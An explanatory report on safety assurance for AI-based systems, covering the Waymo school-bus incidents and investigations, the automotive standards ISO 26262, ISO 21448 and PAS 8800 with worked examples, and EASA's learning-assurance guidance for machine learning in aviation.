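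Waymo's overall safety record gives its position some weight. The company reports 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer overall. Waymo also said in the recall report that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. But the bus hides a child who steps out from behind it until the last moment. The absence of collisions is evidence about harm, but driving past a loading bus is a hazard whether or not a child steps out.

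The school district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January 2026, as Ekbatani reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The NTSB opened its own inquiry that month.

### The morning of 12 January 2026

The best account of any single incident is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the agency published in March and describes as preliminary. It gives this sequence:

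1. At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus stops in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, to pick up students. Its red lights strobe and its two stop arms extend. It is daylight, and the weather is clear.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stops. It is the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars pass the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sends remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
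5. A fourth car passes the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
7. The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it does the same.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer or determined a probable cause yet. In November 2026 it was still investigating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, and had published no final report.

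The recalled fault doesn't seem to explain this incident. With that fault, the software moved the car by itself to clear the way for the bus, but here the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about nearly every step of the incident in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent on 3 December, 40 days beforehand, with answers due on 20 January. The table lists the questions beside the events of that morning and the discipline that would normally answer each question.

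| What happened | Question it raises | Discipline | What NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped, then sent a prompt | What had the software recognised, and how uncertain was it? | AI assurance | How it detects and classifies stopped school buses |
| The agent answered "No" | Could a person answer this prompt reliably from what was on the screen? | Human factors | How it designs and changes the remote assistance interface |
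| The car drove on | What should the car do when the answer conflicts with its sensors? | Systems engineering | The criteria by which the car or the agent decides that it may proceed |
| The car was running the updated software | Had tests of the update covered cases like this one? | Software assurance | Every test and analysis related to the incidents, with results |
| The car was on the road at bus time | When should the company stop driving? | Safety management system | The processes that can lead to grounding the fleet or restricting it |

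### A question to a person in Michigan

The car responded well at first, stopping before any human driver did and staying stopped while it waited for an answer. AI assurance staff would want to know why it requested confirmation. If the software could not recognise strobing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight, its perception had a serious limit in easy conditions, which would be a performance insufficiency rather than a fault. If it did recognise them and Waymo's rules required a person to confirm, the perception was fine and the confirmation step introduced the error. These two explanations call for opposite remedies, and the NTSB has not said which is correct.

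Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that perception might struggle because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, and the situation is rare and has its own rules. He would expect this kind of trouble from a system that uses end-to-end machine learning, in which training covers the whole path from sensor data to driving, but says outsiders don't yet know whether this was the cause.

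The wording of the prompt matters to human factors specialists because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who was sure of one and unsure of the other had no obvious way to say so in one word. "Active signals" is also vague, since it might refer to the lights, the stop arms or both. Separate questions (are red lights flashing? is a stop arm out?) would be easier to answer and would show afterwards which part the agent got wrong.

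Other things could also have misled the agent, though there is no evidence yet for any of them. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so a still image or a poor video link might have made it look unlit. Four cars had driven past the bus before the agent answered, and an agent who saw them could have concluded that the bus was not loading. If most such prompts concern parked buses, "No" is usually right, and people who give the same answer all day begin to expect it. A human factors team could test each of these possibilities by showing recorded scenes to a group of agents, and could have done so before the prompt went into use.

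A wrong "Yes" keeps an empty taxi waiting for perhaps a minute, but a wrong "No" can send it past a child. An interface designed around this difference would let the agent answer "can't tell" and would then keep the car still. In Tempe, Uber relied on an operator to notice danger without any prompt. The Austin agent did get a prompt, but the safety of the manoeuvre again depended on one person, whose task nobody seems to have designed with a wrong "No" in mind.

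For a systems engineer, the main problem is what the car did after remote assistance answered. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, meaning that within set areas and conditions the automated system does all of the driving and no human has to take over. Under the industry's definition, remote assistance is only advice, so the decision to move was the car's. The car moved once the answer arrived, with the stop arms still out. Either the software treated the advice as permission, or it weighed the answer against its sensor data and gave the answer more weight.

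The rule for combining the software's judgment with the agent's can greatly change how often the car makes a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software misreads one active school bus in 100, the agent misreads one in 50, and the car asks about every bus. If the agent's answer is final, the car wrongly passes one bus in 50, twice as many as if it had never asked. If the car may pass only when both find the signals off, and their errors are independent, it wrongly passes one in 5,000. The errors would not be fully independent, because the agent presumably sees the scene through the car's own cameras, and glare or an obstruction would affect both. The second rule would still be much safer.

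It would also leave more cars stuck, for instance behind a bus with a jammed stop arm. Someone with authority over the whole system has to decide how long a car should wait and who can release it, and make those decisions written requirements for both the software and the remote centre.

### Checking that the fix worked

According to the recall report, Waymo installed the November update after "successful validation", but the report does not describe the tests. The update was narrowly aimed at stopping the software from ranking the need to clear the way above the need to stay still for a school bus, though it also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Even if a software assurer had confirmed that the update did all this correctly, a car could still have passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. In the terms of NASA's standard, the update would then have passed verification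 but not validation, because the district needed cars not to pass its stopped buses, whatever the cause.

Driving the cars up to real buses would be one way to validate the update. Waymo tested its software on Austin school buses in December 2025, the month after it finished installing the update.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's opening document, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents and that most happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA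 has found that the update failed.

NHTSA keeps the total confidential but says the majority of its incidents came after the update was complete. The two school districts had publicly reported about 30 cases by mid-January, most of them from before the update was complete. For both to be true, NHTSA must either know of many later cases that the districts had not reported by mid-January, or have left out many of the earlier ones.

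Most of the incidents came after the update, but the violation rate may still have fallen. The period after the update lasted almost a year, and Waymo cars may have passed many more buses in that time. Even if the update had halved the chance of a violation at each bus, most of the incidents could still have come after it. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and those counts are needed to determine whether the rate fell.

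In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging if it is complete, but citations are a poor measure of how the cars behave, because someone has to see a violation and then issue a ticket. Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on observers seeing a violation as it happened. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

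Counting encounters rather than citations would allow a proper test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A fleet the size of Waymo's might collect these fairly quickly, but the software must stay the same in the meantime, or the company must show that its changes could not affect behaviour around buses. Ruling out such effects is hard, since a change to prediction in the August release altered what the cars did at bus stops.

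The comparison with human drivers is also unreliable without the number of encounters. The Safety Board looked at human violation rates, but the recall report gives no figures. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so the human standard may well be low. Koopman adds that a person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, whereas Texas had taken no visible action against Waymo.

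### When to stop driving

The incident on 12 January happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours when the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road. If Waymo had agreed, the car would not have encountered the bus. But Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, and some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. A reader replying to Koopman similarly suggested that worse behaviour in rare cases could be acceptable if the cars save lives overall.

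But Waymo had options between full service and no service. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the bus locations already shown in online tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. He asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when it has documented proof that its cars break a traffic law, and whether people outside the company should take part in the decision.

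Waymo did restrict its driving over a different hazard a few months later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Service began to resume on 25 June.

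The same committee might have treated the two hazards differently for several reasons. Freeway speeds are higher, and a taxi can usually take another road, while stopping during school bus hours would have closed the whole Austin service for much of the day. By the time the committee met about school buses, engineers had also identified a cause and written a fix. That last reason was fair in October but much weaker by January, after cars with the fix had continued to pass stopped buses, one of them in a way the recall report did not describe. A rule set in advance could have led to a different decision, for example a rule that any violation after a declared fix suspends service during bus hours until engineers have explained it.

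In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company halted freeway service across the United States (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One was for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy.

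Waymo has said it supports further discussion of how recalls should work for vehicle software that changes over time. Koopman's proposals would give outsiders more power over when a company must stop operating its cars. One is a points system like the one for human drivers. Repeated dangerous violations would force the company to suspend operations or exclude the situation in which they occurred from its cars' operational design domain. In Austin, that could have taken the cars off the road during school bus hours without Waymo's agreement.

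## Three ISO standards for AI in road vehicles

Carmakers use separate standards for hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, either because a function reaches a limit, as in Tempe, or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the parts of a vehicle that contain AI.

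The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three. They are voluntary, though carmakers often expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO produces faster than a full standard, for fields that are still changing.

### Where one standard stops and the next begins

The pedestrian detector from the first section needs all three standards. If a damaged cable corrupts the camera's picture, ISO 26262 covers the hazard. If every part works but the network misses a person carrying a mattress, ISO 21448 covers it. PAS 8800 gives the AI team a procedure for finding out why the network missed the person and correcting the problem. For example, the training images may not have included anyone carrying a large object.

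PAS 8800, formally titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), has to be used with the other two standards. According to its introduction, it tailors or extends them for AI elements and leaves hazard analysis to them. An AI team that followed only PAS 8800 would have no list of vehicle hazards to work from.

ISO 21448 applies only where a car must understand its surroundings through complex sensors and processing. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, which falls under PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The scope of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, also includes remote assistance where it can lead to a hazard, so it would cover the wrong answer that a Waymo car received in Austin.

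### From the vehicle to the training data and back

PAS 8800 describes an AI safety lifecycle, a sequence of work with loops back to earlier steps:

1. The team responsible for the whole vehicle function gives the AI team its safety requirements and a description of the inputs the AI system will receive.
2. The AI team turns these into measurable AI safety requirements.
3. It chooses a technique and an architecture, prepares the data, and trains and tests the model.
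4. It analyses the errors that testing reveals and changes the requirements, the data or the design.
5. It assembles the evidence into an argument that the AI system is safe enough, and someone evaluates that argument.
6. The vehicle team builds the AI system into the car and tests the whole function.
7. The company monitors the cars on the road, and evaluates and approves any retrained model before release.

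Requirements pass down this chain, and the AI team must report back to the vehicle team if its system does not fully meet one, or meets it only for some inputs. The vehicle team can then add a second sensor, restrict where the car operates, or relax the requirement if it was stricter than necessary for safety. Derived requirements take the same upward route in conventional engineering.

The dataset has its own lifecycle. The team analyses how it could cause a safety problem, writes requirements for it, designs and collects it, checks that it meets the requirements and suits its purpose, and maintains it as conditions change. Each data requirement must be traceable to an AI safety requirement. This restores some of the traceability that is lost with machine learning, because an assurer can trace a hazard to the images the team collected to address it.

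### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through one pass of this process for the British Standards Institution (BSI), using a camera system that finds road signs for a self-driving car. The example starts with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then restates that limit at each lower level in terms that fit that level.

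| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI system | Detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres; place it within 1.2 metres of its true position; limit false detections |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign |
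| Data | Images like those from the car's own camera; only signs used on UK roads; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of conditions |

Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the model's box fits the sign.

Each translation can lose part of the requirement. A car approaching a sign at 30 mph covers the last 80 metres in six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 180 frames in that time. If the model missed 5 percent of them at random, it would still detect every sign many times. But a model tends to miss a dirty or half-hidden sign in frame after frame. A model that never detects one sign in 20 and always detects the others has the same 95 percent detection rate, and the car would drive through one stop sign in 20. To rule this out, the requirement has to specify in how many frames the model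 must detect each sign, a number Hawkins leaves to the system architect.

The model's score has a similar problem because it measures position as the overlap between two boxes in an image, while the vehicle needs distances in metres on the road. Hawkins notes that someone must calculate distances from the video to show that the 0.90 threshold is enough to meet the 1.2-metre limit.

At the data level, the listed conditions combine in 1,728 ways (four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of the rest). The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in every combination would require more than 74,000. Many combinations never occur, and the team filled some gaps with synthetic images, but most of the remaining combinations can have only a handful of examples. The team collected the images in Germany, so it also had to remove signs that UK roads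 don't use.

People who had not worked on the model assembled the data for the final tests and included difficult cases such as obscured signs in fog and low light. They found that the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The stated aim was for the model to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. That comparison needs a human factors study of what drivers see through the same haze, but the published result compares the model only with the 0.90 threshold. If the model does worse than drivers, Hawkins suggests that the vehicle team might limit the car to a certain level of fog, which would change its operational design domain.

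### A battery gauge

An electric car's state of charge is like a fuel gauge reading, but the battery system also uses it to determine when to stop charging. If the estimate is too low, charging can continue after the battery is full, which may make it overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. They paired it with a monitor, a simple program with no AI that can block the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger.

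| Element | Standard |
|---|---|
| The battery function as a whole, and its non-AI parts | ISO 26262 |
| The monitor | ISO 26262 |
| Ordinary code that prepares the readings for the network | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system and the neural network inside it | PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 does not apply here because the system uses no complex sensors. The monitor is a convenient place to divide work between the functional safety team and the AI team. But Skoglund and colleagues warn that it can be assigned all the safety requirements only if it can handle every way the network can fail. They found several kinds of failure that it could not fully handle, such as an estimate that freezes at a plausible value, so some safety requirements still applied to the network.

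They then tested how faulty inputs affect the network's estimates. Using an existing network and a public set of battery measurements at 25°C, they forced single bits in the stored readings to stay at 0 or 1, as a hardware fault might. Each reading occupies 64 bits, and they tested all but the first two. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. This order could not have been predicted from the data alone, because forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings most but the estimates least.

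The damage also depended on how full the battery was. With bits stuck at 1, voltage faults did most harm below about 44 percent charge, current faults above 72.6 percent and temperature faults below 32.9 percent. The harm varied because a fault has no effect while the bit already has the value it is stuck at. The readings are stored on a scale from 0 to 1. When the voltage reading is above half the scale, its eleventh bit is already 1, so a test on a full battery would have missed a fault that holds it at 1. Below half, the bit changes to 0, and the same fault turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6.

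A range check would catch 1.6, because it lies outside the scale. But the same bit stuck at 0 turns 0.9 into 0.225, which looks like a normal reading. The monitor could catch that only by comparing it with something else, and the monitor relies on voltage too. If the voltage sensor itself is faulty, the monitor and the network receive the same wrong reading. The functional safety team therefore has to check that the two do not share a sensor, or that the monitor can detect the fault another way. Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work, and their data covered only discharging, although the severe hazard arises during charging.

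### The driver in the risk rating

ISO 26262 sets the rigour of the work by rating each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together they give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

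Suppose a steering assistant can wrongly pull a car towards the next lane on a busy motorway. The injuries could be fatal (S3) and drivers use motorways all the time (E4). If the driver has both hands on the wheel and easily holds the car in its lane, the event is C1 and the level is B. If the driver has let go and needs a moment to react, it may be C2, and the level is C. If the driver has stopped watching the road, it is C3, and the level is D. The software and the fault are the same in all three cases, but the software team must use more demanding methods of design, review and testing at D than at B.

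Controllability is therefore a prediction about what people will do, and the answer to a human factors question determines how the software team works. Engineers often answer it from their own judgement, and in the brake study in the first section, two analysts never agreed on whether a driver could control the car. Human factors researchers can test controllability in a driving simulator, but they need many drivers to get a firm answer. If all 29 drivers in a test keep control, a company can be 95 percent confident only that more than about 90 percent of drivers would.

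Automation complacency can also make a controllability rating wrong after the car goes on sale, so a C1 that was right for new owners may be wrong a year later. Abbaspour and colleagues expect growing automation to push some systems to higher levels, because drivers will be less able to help. A safety manager should therefore treat each controllability rating as an assumption to check against data from cars in use.

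### A component with no safety rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how a QM label can hide a hazard. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that works only on motorways. An AI component judges whether the car is on one. If an ordinary road runs beside the motorway, the component may confuse the two and offer the feature. A driver who accepts may then let go of the wheel where the car cannot steer safely.

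Under ISO 26262 they rated the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, and noted that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. A team could stop there and treat the component as irrelevant to safety. Under ISO 21448 they again rated the event S2 and C2, but exposure is not a factor at this step, and any event with some severity and some difficulty of control needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. If that risk is too high, PAS 8800 also applies to the AI component.

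The QM result also rests on two debatable ratings. If more drivers used roads beside motorways, the exposure could be E4, and the level would be B. The C2 rating assumes that most drivers would recover, but the car has just signalled that they can let go of the wheel, and the paper notes that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. Changing that rating alone to C3 would give level A. The ISO 26262 analysis might therefore have caught the hazard if someone had asked a human factors specialist how drivers would respond.

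The paper shows that the label can mislead, but not how often this happens in real cars, because it assumes that the remaining risk is too high and does not measure it.

The paper also derives requirements for the AI component as a proof of concept, but their numbers are hard to reconcile. One requirement is at least 99 percent correct results and no more than one false result in ten hours. Another is at least five results a second, which is 180,000 in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 of those to be wrong. The accuracy limit and the limit on false results agree only if a long run of wrong results counts as one false result. The paper also suggests a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false result in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so no more than one in 1,000 false results may lead to such an event. Preventing the rest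 would fall mostly to the driver. The target therefore implies another claim about controllability, much stronger than C2, that no human factors specialist has reviewed.

### One safety case from three sets of evidence

A carmaker that follows all three standards analyses the same feature several times, first for hazards from malfunctions, then for hazards from limits and misuse, then for errors in the AI system, and finally for weaknesses in the dataset. Each analysis has its own documents, and the safety case needs all of them. ISO 26262 alone calls for evidence down to individual units of software, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out.

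*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports interviews with 18 specialists, most of them in the car industry, about working this way. Some knew PAS 8800 well, but hardly any of their organisations had a formal way of following it. Interviewees described conflicting requirements in different standards and evidence that staff collect by hand from many places. One said a common problem is that programmers write a function first and the systems group has to produce the hazard analysis afterwards. The sample is small and mostly Swedish and German, and the findings come from interviews rather than observation. However, the first-round interviewees had 21 years' experience on average, and their complaints are what one would expect from the structure of the standards.

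A safety manager can remove much of the duplication by running one hazard analysis for the whole feature. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis is one suitable method, and PAS 8800 includes an example of it in an annex. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, including the driver, and ask which actions of each would be unsafe and why. This puts faults, limits and misuse in one list. The team can then rate each entry under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, keeping an entry even if one of the two ratings is QM.

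Other tasks fall between the standards, and the manager has to assign them. Human factors specialists should be responsible for the controllability ratings and record the reasons for them. A systems engineer should check that numbers still agree when they pass from vehicle to model to data, since neither the 95 percent of frames nor the 99 percent accuracy quite matched what the level above needed. The manager also needs enough authority to delay a release. One interviewee said that trying to introduce quality from the bottom up almost always burns people out.

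### Extending the standards or replacing them with one

A company could instead start from a single safety case and work out what evidence it needs. UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, takes this approach. Its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case, built from claims, that covers essentially everything relevant to safety, and gives the people writing it long lists of prompts to consider. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a company must show and largely lets the company choose its methods.

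A single argument avoids gaps between standards where a hazard could be missed. It also suits technology that no standard anticipated. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) use a safety case for end-to-end driving AI. They argue that a company cannot rely on standards alone for such a system because no validated ones exist yet. One of the researchers works at Wayve, which develops this kind of AI, but the difficulty is real. A system with no separate stop-sign detector has no component to which a vehicle team can assign the requirement to detect stop signs in 95 percent of frames.

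A goal-based standard, however, puts more weight on the people who write and judge the case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes write safety cases to document decisions they have already made, and that large ones are hard for specialists from other fields to follow. A weak team can write a persuasive argument with a gap in it, whereas a fixed list of tests at least makes a missing test easy to see. The car industry also has thousands of contracts and tools based on ISO 26262, and staff trained to use it. A supplier of brake controllers needs to know which level it must meet, and doesn't need to argue that the whole car is safe.

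UL 4600 could not replace the ISO standards in most cars. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's scope as vehicles that operate without human supervision. It would suit a Waymo taxi, but not the hands-off feature in the Qualcomm example, where the driver remains responsible.

The two approaches also have much in common. ISO writes in PAS 8800 that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, so the document concentrates on helping each project build its own argument. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, praise it for this and recommend it as an interim measure in other industries, though European aviation regulators are developing their own learning process. It makes sense for a carmaker that already follows ISO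 26262 to keep the ISO standards for its components, write one safety case for the whole vehicle, and use UL 4600's prompts to check that case for omissions.

### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three documents. The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a working draft, and comments on the second draft of its vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*). UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with updates for AI. The draft scope still covers only hazards from malfunctions, so the division between the standards seems likely to remain. The next edition of ISO 21448 reached the working draft stage in July 2026.

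ISO plans to turn PAS 8800 into a full standard in several parts. It registered the first two on 7 October 2026; registration is an early stage. The first will define the terms for the series, and the second will contain the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. In June ISO also began a separate report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive examples.

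A later part could usefully cover large language models, which some carmakers now put in their vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models. PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means getting a system to act on the values people intend. The paper also points out that a carmaker that buys a language model usually cannot inspect it or its training, so it cannot do the data work that PAS 8800 assigns to the AI team. The carmaker can only test the model from outside and limit what the model may do in the car.

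## European aviation rules for machine learning

The ISO standards for cars are voluntary, but an aircraft design needs a regulator's approval before the aircraft can enter service. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants that approval. EASA has been publishing guidance on machine learning since 2021 and proposed its first rules on the subject in November 2025. The rules are not yet in force, but EASA can already use the guidance in individual certification projects.

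There is little aviation AI to certify so far. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) report in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that cockpits and air traffic control rooms do not yet use AI in operation, except perhaps for tasks that are not critical to safety, such as weather prediction.

### The existing chain

An aircraft manufacturer starts with the functions of the whole aircraft, such as controlling its path during landing, and works out what would happen if each one failed or did the wrong thing. The results of this functional hazard assessment set a development assurance level for each function, and then for the software and hardware that perform it. The levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Software assurers need more evidence at higher levels. The main software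 standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, shows how the standards connect. Requirements flow from the standard for system development to separate standards for software and electronic hardware. Air traffic control has a parallel set of standards.

Human factors specialists are involved at two points. First, a certification rule on cockpit equipment requires the manufacturer to show that pilots can do their tasks with it and manage their own errors. Second, the hazard assessment considers pilots, because the severity of a failure often depends on whether the crew notice it and respond in time. On the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement by MCAS. This assumption helped to determine how closely engineers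 examined the system, much as a controllability rating does in a car.

The assurance chain depends on tracing code back to requirements, which assurers cannot do for a trained model. SAE International and EUROCAE address this gap with their new standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), and leave the system-level standards unchanged.

### AI levels and three kinds of requirement

EASA classifies AI by how the system and its user divide tasks, also called function allocation. EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, and its detailed guidance splits each of the upper three levels in two. The table's examples for levels 1A to 3A come from HAIKU, a European research project that Stroeve and colleagues describe.

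| Level | Division of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Processing sensor data in the background |
| 1A | The system helps a person take in information | A dashboard of incidents at London Luton airport |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose | Support for a single pilot recovering from a sudden shock |
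| 2A | The system proposes a solution and carries it out under the person's direction | Ordering arrivals and departures on a runway |
| 2B | The system chooses and acts, and the person supervises and can override it | Finding another airport in bad weather (between 2A and 2B) |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | Coordinating drones and air taxis over a city |
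| 3B | No person is involved | |

EASA adjusts its requirements to both the AI level and the assurance level, because the AI level does not measure danger. A Level 1 display that shows a runway in the wrong place could mislead a pilot in fog, while a more independent system might do a job where errors hardly matter.

Under AI assurance, developers must show that the system performs its function within a declared set of conditions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as requiring data that accurately represent those conditions, with traceable sources and independent sets for training, validation and testing. The system may not keep learning in service. Developers must retrain it offline and release each update through a documented change process, and operators must monitor its performance.

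EASA says that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, and its human factors requirements are more detailed. One is that the system must tolerate its users' errors. Another is that the developer must specify when an explanation will appear, given how urgent the situation is. Even an accurate explanation doesn't help a controller in the moment if it arrives after they have had to act.

The ethics requirements cover fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. These may seem less relevant to flight-deck systems than to other uses covered by EASA's guidance, such as software that assesses trainee pilots, where an unfair error could end a career. In its 2022 special condition for small aircraft, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, EASA explained that existing specifications did not deal adequately with explainability or ethics.

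Ethics also overlaps with human factors and AI assurance. EASA's list of ethics questions has seven headings, including human oversight and technical robustness, which specialists in those two areas also examine.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side from the aircraft to the lines of code, and verification running back up the right. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. The first V covers the data and the training, and the second covers the software that will fly. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, calls this "learning assurance" and describes it as the counterpart of development assurance for ordinary software.

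The steps below follow EASA's sequence, using the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. EASA has studied such a system with the company Daedalean, but the details here are invented.

1. The system team gives the camera component its requirements and an assurance level. For example, the component must place the runway within a set distance of its true position.
2. The component team defines the operational design domain, such as runway lengths, approach angles, light and visibility. It then writes requirements for the data and the model.
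3. Data specialists collect and label images across that domain. They keep separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
4. The team decides what kind of model to use, how to measure its errors and what score counts as success.
5. The team trains several models and selects one.
6. Testers run the chosen model on images it has never processed, including difficult ones. This completes the first V.
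7. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers to save time and memory.
8. They test the converted version, because the conversion can change its outputs.
9. Independent reviewers check that the data met its requirements and that the training followed the plan.
10. Engineers install the component in the aircraft system, and the system team verifies the requirements from step 1.

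At step 1, the process takes its requirements and assurance level from the system safety assessment. At step 10, it returns the measured performance, for instance one badly wrong runway position in 1,000 approaches, with more errors when the sun is low. The safety team then has to decide whether the rest of the aircraft can tolerate these errors. If not, the team can narrow the operational design domain, add a monitor or send the component team back to step 2.

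Some findings need action before step 10. If data specialists discover at step 3 that they have no images of snow-covered runways, either the domain has to exclude snow or someone has to collect more data. Excluding snow would be a derived requirement because it affects when pilots may use the system, and the pilots' procedures and training would have to change too.

The declared domain partly replaces the lost traceability, and EASA treats it as a "proxy" for tracing, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest draft. An assurer can no longer say which requirement led to an output, but can say whether the output arose within the conditions that the developers tested. This assurance is weaker, since a model can be wrong within its domain. It also depends heavily on how well the developers describe the domain. Werner's *Formulating a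 Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have given no guidance on which tools and methods to use.

### How much testing can show

Measured performance matters more for a learned component than for ordinary software, because some errors are expected. A component that fails each independent trial with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* trials in a row. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester must run *n* trials without a failure, where *n* is large enough that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

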